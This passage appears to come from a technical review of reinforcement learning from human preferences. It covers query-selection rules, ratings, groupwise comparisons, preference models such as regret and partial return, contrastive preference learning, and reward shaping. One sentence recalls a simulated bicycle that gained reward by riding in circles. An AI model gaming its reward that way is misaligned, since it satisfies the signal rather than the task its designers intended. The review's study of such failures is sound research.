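Many randomly chosen pairs of clips would have predictable answers, so Christiano and colleagues generated ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which their three reward networks disagreed most. On some tasks, this method did worse than random choice.

PEBBLE normally uses a different rule, which picks the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to 50%, where entropy (a measure of uncertainty) is highest. Kaufmann and colleagues object that these pairs contain the most similar clips, which are the hardest for a person to judge. A pair can also have a probability near 50% under every plausible reward function, in which case the person's answer won't help to choose between those functions.

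Expected information gain takes this into account. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, write it as

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward function)

H is the entropy, and the average runs over the reward functions that are still plausible. Suppose two functions are left and equally likely:

| Pair of clips | Chance of A under function 1 | Under function 2 | Average entropy | Information gain |
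|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Functions disagree | 95% | 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Obvious choice | 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 |

A rule based on average entropy selects the nearly identical clips, and the annotator's answer provides no information about the reward function. Information gain and a disagreement rule would both select the pair on which the reward functions disagree. Information gain also favours questions that the annotator can answer confidently.

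Representing all the plausible reward functions is manageable when r̂ is a weighted sum of a few features, but for a network with a million weights, a full description of the uncertainty would need a million-by-million table of numbers. Zhou and Biyik instead track uncertainty along only a few directions in the space of weights and update it after each answer. On standard robot benchmarks, their method needed no more comparisons than four alternative methods, sometimes fewer, and ran much faster. The policies trained on its reward functions were competitive with those trained using the alternatives.

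Most experiments suggest that choosing clips carefully helps somewhat, mainly on difficult tasks. In PEBBLE's tests, both the entropy and the disagreement rules beat random choice for the four-legged robot but did no better on two simpler tasks. The annotator was a program with access to the true rewards, so it could answer even the hardest questions correctly, which may overstate the benefit of the entropy rule. *LEMUR* (2026), on learning from teachers with conflicting preferences, reports only a modest gain from entropy-based selection. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered much more than the choice of clips.

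Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. When clips are very short, however, annotators spend most of their time working out what is happening. The researchers chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

A selection rule can also waste questions on behaviour that no longer matters. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the agent gains little from an accurate reward in situations its current policy never reaches. Some methods therefore favour recent clips. It is not yet known which rule suits which task.

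### Ratings

An annotator comparing two bad clips can only choose the less bad one or call it a tie. With ratings, the annotator can mark both as bad, and each rating on an eight-level scale can carry up to three bits of information. But the annotator has to use the scale consistently.

R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, uses only the order of the ratings. It draws one clip from each rating level, computes the discounted sum of each clip's predicted rewards, and ranks the clips by these totals. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) and 2 (good) and predicted totals of 3, 5 and 4, their predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, so the loss is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.67. R4 uses a smoothed version of the ranks because ordinary ranks jump when two totals cross and provide no useful gradient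 for gradient descent. Unlike an earlier rating method, R4 does not require fixed boundaries between levels or pull all clips with the same rating towards the same total.

The paper compared R4 with that earlier method and three methods that learn from comparisons, including PEBBLE, on six simulated tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than all of them on three tasks and reached higher final performance on four. Each method received the same number of answers, so a person rating clips for R4 would have watched half as many as a person comparing pairs. However, a program generated the ratings from the coded reward, so they were probably more consistent than a person's would be.

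The study with eight people addresses this only in part. Participants gave 100 ratings per task and chose their own number of levels, from four to 12. Despite this variation, R4 did almost as well with their ratings as with simulated ones, and clearly better than the earlier rating method. Participants rated their workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But nobody in the study compared clips, so it cannot show that ratings are better or easier than comparisons. The paper cites an earlier study in which people found rating less demanding than comparing. That finding doesn't contradict Christiano and colleagues, who were concerned with consistency rather than effort.

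### Comparing groups of clips

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) keeps comparisons but lets people judge many clips at once. The program sorts the agent's recent clips by similarity into a tree, which it displays as a circular chart. The annotator selects two branches, removes any clips that don't belong, and decides which group is better. From groups of five and three clips, the program creates five pairs, enough for each clip to appear at least once. The researchers had tried using every possible pair, which would be 15 in this example, but the resulting policies often got stuck at mediocre behaviour.

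Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning trained the one-legged robot with both interfaces, giving feedback for 21 minutes through each. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the groupwise interface, and the share of preferences that contradicted the coded reward fell from 12.8% to 10.8%. The groupwise interface led to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions. Average reward was about 61% higher, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the groupwise interface more efficient but harder to use and more tiring.

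Preferences derived from one group judgement may be less informative than the same number of separate answers. In a simulation with equal numbers of preferences, group comparisons chosen by the program did worse than ordinary pairs. Groups chosen by a simulated user did better than those chosen by the program, and slightly but not significantly better than ordinary pairs. However, the simulated user had access to the true returns and spread its choices evenly from bad to good behaviour, while people exploring the chart have to find such a range themselves.

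### How few labels are enough?

Many recent methods work offline, learning from a fixed collection of recordings without the agent practising during training. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,000 comparisons as standard for testing such methods. Its own method first learns from the recordings, without any reward, which states tend to follow from which actions. It compresses this knowledge so that a task corresponds to a list of a few hundred numbers. The comparisons are then needed mainly to determine those numbers, rather than to train a separate reward network from scratch. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, using 200 comparisons instead of 2,000 reduced performance by only about 10%. Yang and colleagues also tested the method on three sets of human comparisons for robot-hand and robot-arm tasks. It was well ahead of the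 best alternative on one, about level on another and slightly behind on the third.

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, started with 10 labelled pairs of clips. They used a network pretrained on large collections of human activity videos to measure how similar clips are, and copied preferences from labelled clips to similar unlabelled ones. If one unlabelled clip resembles the winners among the labelled pairs and another resembles the losers, their method marks the first as preferred. This produced labels for thousands more pairs, and the resulting policies outperformed those of other offline methods given similarly few labels. In the benchmark tests, a program rather than a person labelled the original 10 pairs. With so few labels, a single human mistake could spread to many of the copied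 ones.

| Method | Comparisons | Other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, robots | 700 | Live practice |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 | Live practice |
| Lee and colleagues, walking and running | 400 to 1,400 | Live practice, 10,000 steps of free exploration |
| Yang and colleagues | 200 to 2,000 | Recordings, pretraining without rewards |
| Luu and colleagues | 10 | Recordings, a pretrained video network |

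The methods solve different tasks, so the table is not a ranking. Much of the apparent reduction in human answers comes from using other resources. *UBP2* (2026) learns a reward function together with a model of the agent's environment, without earlier recordings of the task or pretrained models.

Also, most of these counts are of answers from programs rather than people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than themselves.

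## What a person compares: rewards collected or quality of decisions

Suppose an annotator watches two clips from the three-cell corridor. In one, the agent walks from cell 1 to cell 3, next to the goal, and in the other it walks from cell 3 to cell 1. Most people would presumably prefer the first clip, but the formula that Christiano and colleagues used gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. The formula depends only on the rewards collected within each clip, and both clips show two steps with a reward of −1 each. Simulated annotators usually follow the same rule, so tests that rely on them cannot show whether people do.

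### Five candidate statistics

The logistic formula compares segments using a statistic, a number that summarises how good each segment is. Researchers have proposed at least five, shown here without discounting. Each sum runs over the steps in the segment.

| Statistic | Formula |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r |
| Regret (lower is better) | Σ [V∗(s) − Q∗(s, a)] |
| Change in expected return | Σ r + V∗(last state) − V∗(first state) |
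| Bootstrapped return | Σ r + V(last state) |
| Advantage under an imagined policy | Σ A^imagined(s, a) |

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as an alternative to partial return. Regret measures the quality of decisions by adding up how far each action falls short of the best one available. The change in expected return measures how much the agent's prospects have improved or worsened, counting the rewards it has collected on the way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat this change as a separate model from regret because it includes luck.

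*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) introduces bootstrapped return, which adds the rewards in the clip to V, the annotator's own estimate of the rewards that will follow. This estimate may be wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the version in which V is the true optimal value. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) modifies the regret model by replacing the optimal policy with the policy that the annotator expects the agent to have after training.

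Some of these statistics coincide in simple cases. When every action has only one possible outcome, the regret of a step is V∗(s) − r − V∗(s′). Summing over the steps cancels all state values except the first and last, so regret is the negative of the change in expected return. If both segments also start in the same state, the value of that state cancels in the comparison, and bootstrapped return with correct optimal values gives the same probabilities. If both segments also run until the task ends, no future reward remains, so partial return gives the same probabilities too. Advantage under an imagined policy equals negated regret whenever the annotator imagines an optimal agent.

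The two walks in the corridor start and end in different places, so most of the statistics give conflicting comparisons of them. The last row applies if the annotator imagines the coin-flipping beginner.

| Statistic | Walk from 1 to 3 | Walk from 3 to 1 | Chance of preferring the walk to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Regret | 0 | 4 | 98% |
| Change in expected return | 0 | −4 | 98% |
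| Bootstrapped return, optimal values | −3 | −5 | 88% |
| Advantage over the coin-flipper | +4 | −8 | over 99.9% |

Bootstrapped return gives a less extreme probability because it doesn't depend on where the agent started. The difference is clearer with single-step clips. A step right from cell 1 and a step left from cell 3 both earn a reward of −1 and end in cell 2, so their bootstrapped returns are equal. Their regrets are 0 and 2, so the regret model gives the step right an 88% chance of being preferred.

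### The wall, the lottery ticket and the cliff road

Knox and colleagues illustrate the weakness of partial return with a car near a brick wall. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. In the first clip, a car that was safe ends up speeding towards a wall it can no longer avoid. It hasn't hit anything yet, so its partial return is 0. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape, for a partial return of −5. A person who compared partial returns would prefer the first clip, even though the car is about to crash. The first clip has a regret of 100, whereas the second has a regret of 0 if a scrape was the best possible outcome.

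A lottery ticket shows how regret differs from the change in expected return. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has one chance in 10,000 of paying 1,000. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so the regret of buying it is 0.9 whether or not it wins. In a clip where the ticket wins, the partial return and the change in expected return are both 999, so the models based on them predict that people will prefer this clip to one in which nobody buys a ticket. The regret model predicts a 71% chance that people will prefer the clip without a ticket.

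Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how researchers ask the question. Either kind of judgement leaves something out. When someone buys a lottery ticket, regret gives the same score whether the ticket wins or loses, while partial return can make a foolish purchase look wise if the ticket wins. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of preference, which together would show that winning is better than losing but that buying a ticket is still a mistake.

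In Dandekar and colleagues' example, one car drives to its destination along the edge of a cliff, and another takes a longer road inland. For a perfect driver, the cliff road is better and has no regret. But if the cliff road earns 10 more points and going over the edge loses 1,000, an annotator who expects the trained car to go over 5% of the time would consider the cliff road about 40 points worse. If the annotator instead assumes perfect driving and the trained car makes mistakes, their preference for the cliff road could lead to a disaster.

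### The delivery-task study

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by recruiting participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The participants judged clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the task. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick. Some cells contained a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1.

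Participants first learned these amounts from instructions and by driving the van themselves. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. For each pair, they could choose one clip, call the two equal or say they couldn't tell. The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers and excluded anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

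Because everyone had learned the same rewards, the researchers could calculate the partial return and the regret of every clip. They measured how well each statistic predicted people's answers, using the cross-entropy loss. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 and regret had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to giving the clip that the person chose a probability of about 54% for partial return and 57% for regret. Regret was the better predictor, but neither statistic predicted individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since the loss on any answer of "equal" is at least 0.69.

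Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to choose the clip in which the value of the van's position had improved more. Partial return cannot explain this tendency. The change in expected return explains it as well as regret does, because the two are equivalent in a task where the outcome of every move is certain.

Knox and colleagues next fitted reward functions to the answers under each model, without using the true rewards. This is harder with regret, because regret depends on optimal values, which change whenever the fitted rewards change. Recalculating them at every update would be slow, so the researchers prepared a set of policies in advance and estimated how often each would encounter each feature of the task, such as a coin or a sheep. They multiplied these counts by the current rewards to get each policy's value, and used the highest value to approximate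 the optimal one.

The researchers divided the answers at random into equal parts and learned from each part separately. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving, although the average return was nearly always higher with regret. With about 18 to 90 answers, regret produced near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the results of partial return. Without that batch, the policies learned with partial return did worse than random driving.

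In 100 randomly generated versions of the task, simulated annotators followed each model exactly. The regret model again led to near-optimal policies more often at every number of comparisons. Its advantage therefore comes partly from answers that are more useful for learning in these tasks, not only from how well it describes people.

### Can people learn to compare differently?

An algorithm's designers could try to get annotators to use the statistic it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the same kind of delivery task. They taught everyone the rewards, including control groups that received no further help. The table shows whether people's answers moved towards the intended model, compared with the control group.

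| Change | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the statistic beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it, then switch to another game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |
| Reword the question, game with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significantly |

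Displaying the statistic also led to better reward functions at almost every number of comparisons. But a designer who can display it must already know the rewards, and so doesn't need to learn them from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this experiment as a proof of concept.

Training is more practical. Participants practised calculating the statistic and received feedback on their answers. In the real comparisons, the researchers asked one group which path had the highest "score so far" and the other which had the highest possible final score. Participants' answers fitted the formula better, arguably because they were calculating a score rather than reporting a preference.

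The better fit came with better reward functions in the group trained on regret, but in the group trained on partial return, the learned reward functions were worse than those from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to aspects of the reward function that comparisons of partial return leave undetermined. People's answers can therefore follow a model closely and still be poor data for learning a reward function.

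When people trained on the delivery task moved to a spaceship game, only the training on partial return carried over. Those trained on regret said they found it harder to concentrate and to follow the rule. They also had less room to change, because the control group already fitted the regret model better than the group trained on partial return fitted the partial return model. The reward functions learned from both trained groups still improved.

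The easiest intervention was to change the question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to a random location, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge the change in expected return. This moved answers significantly towards regret.

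The training and question experiments were small. Each group had only nine or 10 people, but the significance tests treated every answer as a separate observation. The researchers also excluded many participants for poor understanding. They removed 33 of 60 people in the first question experiment. In the first training experiment, they removed nine of 19 from the control group but only one of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

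### Beliefs about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's answers depend on how capable they think the agent is. They asked participants to help improve a simulated self-driving car by judging 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, and both obeyed the law. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither.

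The researchers recruited 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks, and analysed 46 from each group. They used only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the other person. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

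The result suggests that beliefs about the agent influence preferences, but a crash video could also make people more nervous about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and a language model found more safety concerns in the comments from those who had seen the crash. However, these participants may just have been describing the video.

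Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should ideally have a realistic view of the best policy the agent could have after training. They tested this with simulated annotators in a small grid with cliffs, where the agent took a random action some fraction of the time. A completely reliable agent earned 7.9 points on average when the annotator assumed it was reliable, but only 3.5 when the annotator assumed that half its actions were random. An agent whose actions really were random half the time averaged −7.4 points when the annotator assumed this and −8.5 when the annotator assumed it was reliable.

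The correct belief usually worked best, but when 10% of the agent's actions were random, the agent earned 3.1 points with an annotator who assumed perfect reliability and only 1.5 with one who knew the true rate. Dandekar and colleagues also prove a bound for the simple case of single-step comparisons with no random errors. If the annotator's estimate of one action value differs from the ideal by δ, the resulting policy loses at most δ / (1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, an error of 1 leads to a loss of at most 10.

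One recommendation is to show annotators recordings of the current agent and update the recordings as it learns. The recordings should be representative, because a designer who showed only successes could steer annotators towards the answers the designer wanted.

### Does the annotator know what optimal behaviour is?

The main objection to regret is that it assumes an annotator who understands how the world works and can recognise optimal behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy find this unrealistic in many applications, because people build AI systems partly to make decisions they cannot make well themselves.

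In their example, a robot should reach a treasure on the right-hand side of a grid. The annotator wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. The learning algorithm correctly models the left side as a dead end, and it interprets the preference as if the annotator knew this too. It therefore infers that something on the left is valuable and will send the robot there.

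Bootstrapped return avoids this by fitting two functions to the comparisons, one for the reward r and one for the annotator's expectations V. The false belief raises V near the left edge but doesn't change r. The agent can then discard V and plan with r and its own, correct map. Similarly, an annotator may often choose chess clips in which a player captures the opponent's queen, but only because the annotator expects the capture to lead to a win.

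Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation is possible under two assumptions. The annotator's preferences about the long run must follow some reward function, and the annotator must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Marklund and Van Roy also tested the method with two simulated annotators who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. One believed that robots could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both.

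This flexibility requires a lot of data. Recovering the rewards of 25 cells fairly accurately took about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same cell, because V then cancels. If people actually compare partial returns, an algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can still learn the right rewards by setting V to zero everywhere.

Regret has no such fallback. Suppose an agent is in a good state, where staying brings a tiny penalty. Moving away brings no penalty but leads to a bad state, where every action brings a penalty of 1. An annotator who compares only immediate rewards will slightly prefer moving. An algorithm that interprets this preference as a comparison of regret will conclude that moving is the better decision, and the agent will leave the good state.

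The evidence that people use bootstrapped return is weak. Marklund and Van Roy cite Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that fitted rewards partly reflect later ones, but it concerned simulated annotators, which compared only sums of rewards. The human answers about Enduro are better evidence, though regret would also explain them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left bootstrapped return out of their human studies.

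Knox and colleagues acknowledge that regret will fit less well when annotators lack expertise. They point out that learning from demonstrations usually relies on a similar assumption, that people can act almost optimally. They also designed the delivery task so that participants could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route, and regret still predicted their answers better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that untrained people in their control groups leaned towards regret, apparently approximating it by intuition.

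These replies are fairly convincing about optimal behaviour, because annotators can evidently notice a poor route without working out the best one. The replies do not address false beliefs about how the world works, because all the participants had learned the rules of the delivery task and the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood them.

### Contrastive preference learning

Under the regret model, a policy can be learned without fitting a reward function first. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple algorithm that fits the optimal advantage A∗ directly to the comparisons. The agent then takes the action with the highest fitted value, much as a TAMER agent does with predicted feedback.

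Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, go further and skip the advantage function too. They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random. A number α sets the size of the bonus. In this framework, the optimal policy and its advantages determine each other:

π∗(a | s) = exp(A∗(s, a) / α), so A∗(s, a) = α log π∗(a | s)

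Hejna and colleagues substitute the right-hand expression into the regret model. A segment's score is then the sum of γᵗ α log π(a | s) over its steps, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until the scores predict people's choices.

Suppose α and γ are both 1 and each clip has two steps. If the policy gives every action in both clips a probability of 0.5, the clips have the same score and the predicted preference is 50%. If training raises the probabilities in the preferred clip to 0.8 and lowers those in the other to 0.2, the prediction becomes

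(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 94%

The algorithm learns to imitate the preferred clip and avoid the rejected one, using only supervised learning. Fitted advantages are valid only if exp(A/α) sums to 1 over all the actions in a state, which is hard to enforce when a robot has infinitely many possible movements. Working with a policy's probabilities avoids this problem because they meet the condition automatically. If the segments have only one step and start from the same state, the method reduces to direct preference optimisation, a well-known way of training language models.

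With unlimited comparisons from people whose choices follow the regret model, contrastive preference learning finds the optimal policy. With limited data, many policies can fit the answers equally well, including some that favour actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip slightly less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

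Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, using recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. The main alternative learned a reward function first and then applied offline reinforcement learning. When the robot received exact measurements of its surroundings and each clip appeared in only one comparison, contrastive preference learning did better in five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, the two methods performed about equally well. Contrastive preference learning trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the alternative, and used less than a quarter as many parameters. But the preferences came from a program that estimated regret, so they fit the method's central assumption that preferences reflect regret.

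The results with human preferences were mixed. Hejna and colleagues used existing sets of 100 or 500 answers comparing clips of simulated walking and hopping robots. On one hopping dataset, their method scored 109, while an earlier method that learns a reward function scored 87. On one walking dataset, their method scored 48 and the earlier one scored 77. The two methods scored about the same on the second walking dataset, and theirs scored somewhat lower on the second hopping dataset. They suspect that the answers behind the poor walking result did not follow regret, because a single person gave them according to rules planned in advance. Such answers are weak evidence of how people in general compare clips.

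Hejna and colleagues also note that the method assumes a known discount factor, which would be difficult to explain to an annotator. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still adopts the method, both because of the doubts about partial return and because it avoids the difficult reinforcement learning step.

### SP3O: judging the agent on its current course

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, share the worry that annotators may not know the optimal policy. They propose a statistic between partial return and regret, which requires annotators only to predict how the agent they are watching would continue. For a segment of L steps, it is

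rewards from the first L − 1 steps + γ^(L − 1) × Q^current(last state, last action)

Q^current is the action value under the policy that produced the clip. For the coin-flipper in the corridor, with γ = 1, the walk from cell 1 to cell 3 scores −8 and the walk back scores −14. The statistic therefore favours the walk towards the goal, as regret does, but the annotator only has to consider how a coin-flipper would continue. COACH is similarly based on the agent's actual behaviour.

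The algorithm that learns from these comparisons is also called SP3O. It collects many answers about each pair of clips, then inverts the logistic formula to convert the share favouring one clip into an estimated difference in score. It then makes the actions in higher-scoring clips more likely, by an amount that depends on the difference. It doesn't need a learned reward or a separate network for estimating values.

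The length of the clips matters because people's predictions can be wrong. Assmus and colleagues show that, with high probability, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L − 1) × ν

N is the total number of steps shown to annotators, ν is the largest error in their predictions, and δ is the small probability that the bound fails. Longer clips postpone the prediction, so discounting shrinks its error more. With γ at 0.99, discounting reduces the error to 96% of its size in five-step clips and 61% in 50-step clips. But longer clips mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time, which increases the first term. In tests with a simulated running robot, the best clip length grew as annotators saw more steps, as the formula implies.

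Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on three simulated robots against three other methods that learn without a reward function. On the longest tasks, SP3O did best for all three robots with at least one of the clip lengths they tried. But a program supplied all the preferences, and its prediction of an agent's future was the reward the agent actually went on to collect in the same recording. The experiments therefore do not show whether people can predict an agent's future well enough. Using human annotators would also be expensive, because the program gave 50 answers about every pair and SP3O needs new answers throughout training.

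## What feedback leaves undetermined about the reward

Two people can want different things from an agent and still give the same answer to every comparison, so an algorithm that learns from their answers cannot tell them apart, however many it collects. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function partially identifiable when several candidates fit even unlimited data. The paper adds that this ambiguity is often harmless, because an algorithm that only needs a good policy can use any of the candidates if they all have the same optimal policies. The ambiguity causes trouble when their optimal policies differ.

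### Changes that keep the same policies optimal

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. For example, if each step in the corridor gives a reward of −2 instead of −1, every return doubles and the policies keep the same order.

The other safe change is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward, where Φ is a state's potential. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* established that this keeps the same policies optimal, and adding up the supplements is a quick way to see why. If an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of its supplements is

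[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Every later term cancels in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent is already in s₀, so its actions can't change this amount. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change.

The last term also has to vanish. In an endless task, discounting shrinks it to 0 as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of 0. If the goal had a potential of 5 and γ were 1, the agent would receive an extra 5 for finishing, which could make finishing better than continuing when the original reward favors continuing.

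Without discounting, the extra rewards from potential-based shaping add up to zero around any loop, just as a hike that ends where it began has no net climb. The simulated bicycle could gain reward by riding in circles because its extra reward was not potential-based.

### Adding praise to a coded reward

Human feedback usually doesn't have this form either. Take the corridor trainer who gives +1 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left, and suppose a designer multiplies this feedback by a weight β and adds it to the coded reward of −1 per step. With no discounting, a lap between cells 2 and 3 earns

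−2 + 0.5β

If β is below 4, each lap has a negative net reward, so the agent leaves for the goal. Above 4, the net reward is positive and the agent never leaves. The trainer's feedback is correct in every cell and the coded reward describes the task perfectly, but their sum describes a different task. A designer who adds the two has to find a safe weight, which depends on both the coded reward and the trainer's habits.

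In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested eight ways of combining human feedback with a coded reward, under the name TAMER+RL. They took two already trained TAMER models of human feedback for the mountain car task, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the 19. They used each model to help train a Sarsa(λ) agent over 500 episodes and scored the agent only on the coded reward.

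One of the eight methods turned the feedback into a potential, using the highest predicted feedback in each state as Φ. This method had the least effect. The corridor shows why that might happen, since the best action in every cell earns +1 from the trainer, so all the cells have the same potential, and moving between them earns no supplement if γ is 1. Knox and Stone concluded that the feedback mostly indicated which action was better in a given state and contained little information about which states were better. They add that trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

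Three of the four methods that beat Sarsa(λ) in both total reward and final performance gradually reduced the weight on human feedback, and none of the four worst methods did. Knox and Stone multiplied this weight by 0.98 after each episode, so about 13% was left after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500. Feedback then guides the agent early on, while the coded reward determines what it eventually learns. Most of the methods that finished ahead of Sarsa(λ) stayed ahead even when it had twice as many training episodes.

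*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) then compared the four successful methods more closely and added a second task, cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In the table, Ĥ is the predicted human feedback, R is the coded reward, and Q is the agent's estimate of action values.

| Method | How the agent uses the feedback |
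|---|---|
| Add to the reward | Learns from R + βĤ |
| Add to the action value | Uses Q + βĤ to choose actions and to update Q |
| Bias the choice | Uses Q + βĤ only to choose actions |
| Share control | Takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β |

Biasing the choice of action and sharing control worked best. On both tasks, they beat Sarsa(λ) alone and the TAMER policy alone, over the whole run and at the end. Adding human feedback to the action value came next. Adding it to the reward helped in mountain car but made no significant difference in cart pole, even with the best weight Knox and Stone tried. This is striking because researchers had usually recommended adding feedback to the reward.

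Their explanation is that the two best methods change only what the agent tries. The agent still learns accurate values from the coded reward, whereas adding feedback to the reward distorts those values until the feedback fades. In Santaniello and colleagues' later experiment with brain signals, adding the signal to the reward also did little, which fits this pattern. Still, two small tasks are a narrow basis for a general rule, and one of the researchers trained the cart pole model.

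The methods' performance also depended on the agent's initial action values. If these are all too high, an action's value falls once the agent has tried it. Human guidance leads the agent to good actions first, so their values fall first, and the untried bad actions start to look better. Nearly all of the eight methods did better with low initial values, although Sarsa(λ) on its own did better with high ones. Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the guarantee doesn't cover how fast the agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that initial action values matter for this kind of shaping too, as does the size of the task's own rewards, and they derive a simple shift of the potential that speeds up learning.

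In these experiments, the trainer finished giving feedback before the agent started learning from the coded reward. Knox and Stone also built a version in which a trainer can give feedback at any time. The weight on the feedback rises in situations similar to those the trainer has recently responded to and decays elsewhere. Agents trained this way earned more reward than Sarsa(λ) alone, and in cart pole even the least successful combination earned almost twice as much. But each condition had only three runs, and the trainer was one of the researchers.

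### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Unlike TAMER+RL agents, an agent that learns only from comparisons has no coded reward to correct the human signal, so the comparisons alone have to determine the task.

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if unlimited answers from it would determine which policies are optimal. The test is generous because it assumes that an annotator follows the model exactly and judges every possible pair of clips of a given length infinitely often. The algorithm then finds the reward function and discount factor that best fit these answers. The model is not identifiable if the best fit can have different optimal policies from the annotator's own reward function.

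The partial return model fails this test in three ways. The most damaging is that its predictions for clips of equal length don't change when a constant is added to every reward. Suppose each step in the corridor earns +1 instead of −1. Any two clips of two steps now have partial returns of +2 each instead of −2. The difference between them is still zero, so the model still predicts a 50% chance for either clip. The same is true at any clip length, and noise in the answers doesn't help distinguish the two rewards. Yet the agent should hurry to the goal at −1 per step and avoid it for as long as it can at +1.

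Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank if every episode has the same length. In a 100-step episode, adding 2 to each reward adds 200 to every policy's return. This is why it mattered that episodes in Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks were equally long. Knox and colleagues suspect that fixing episode lengths became common partly because the partial return model performs so badly without it.

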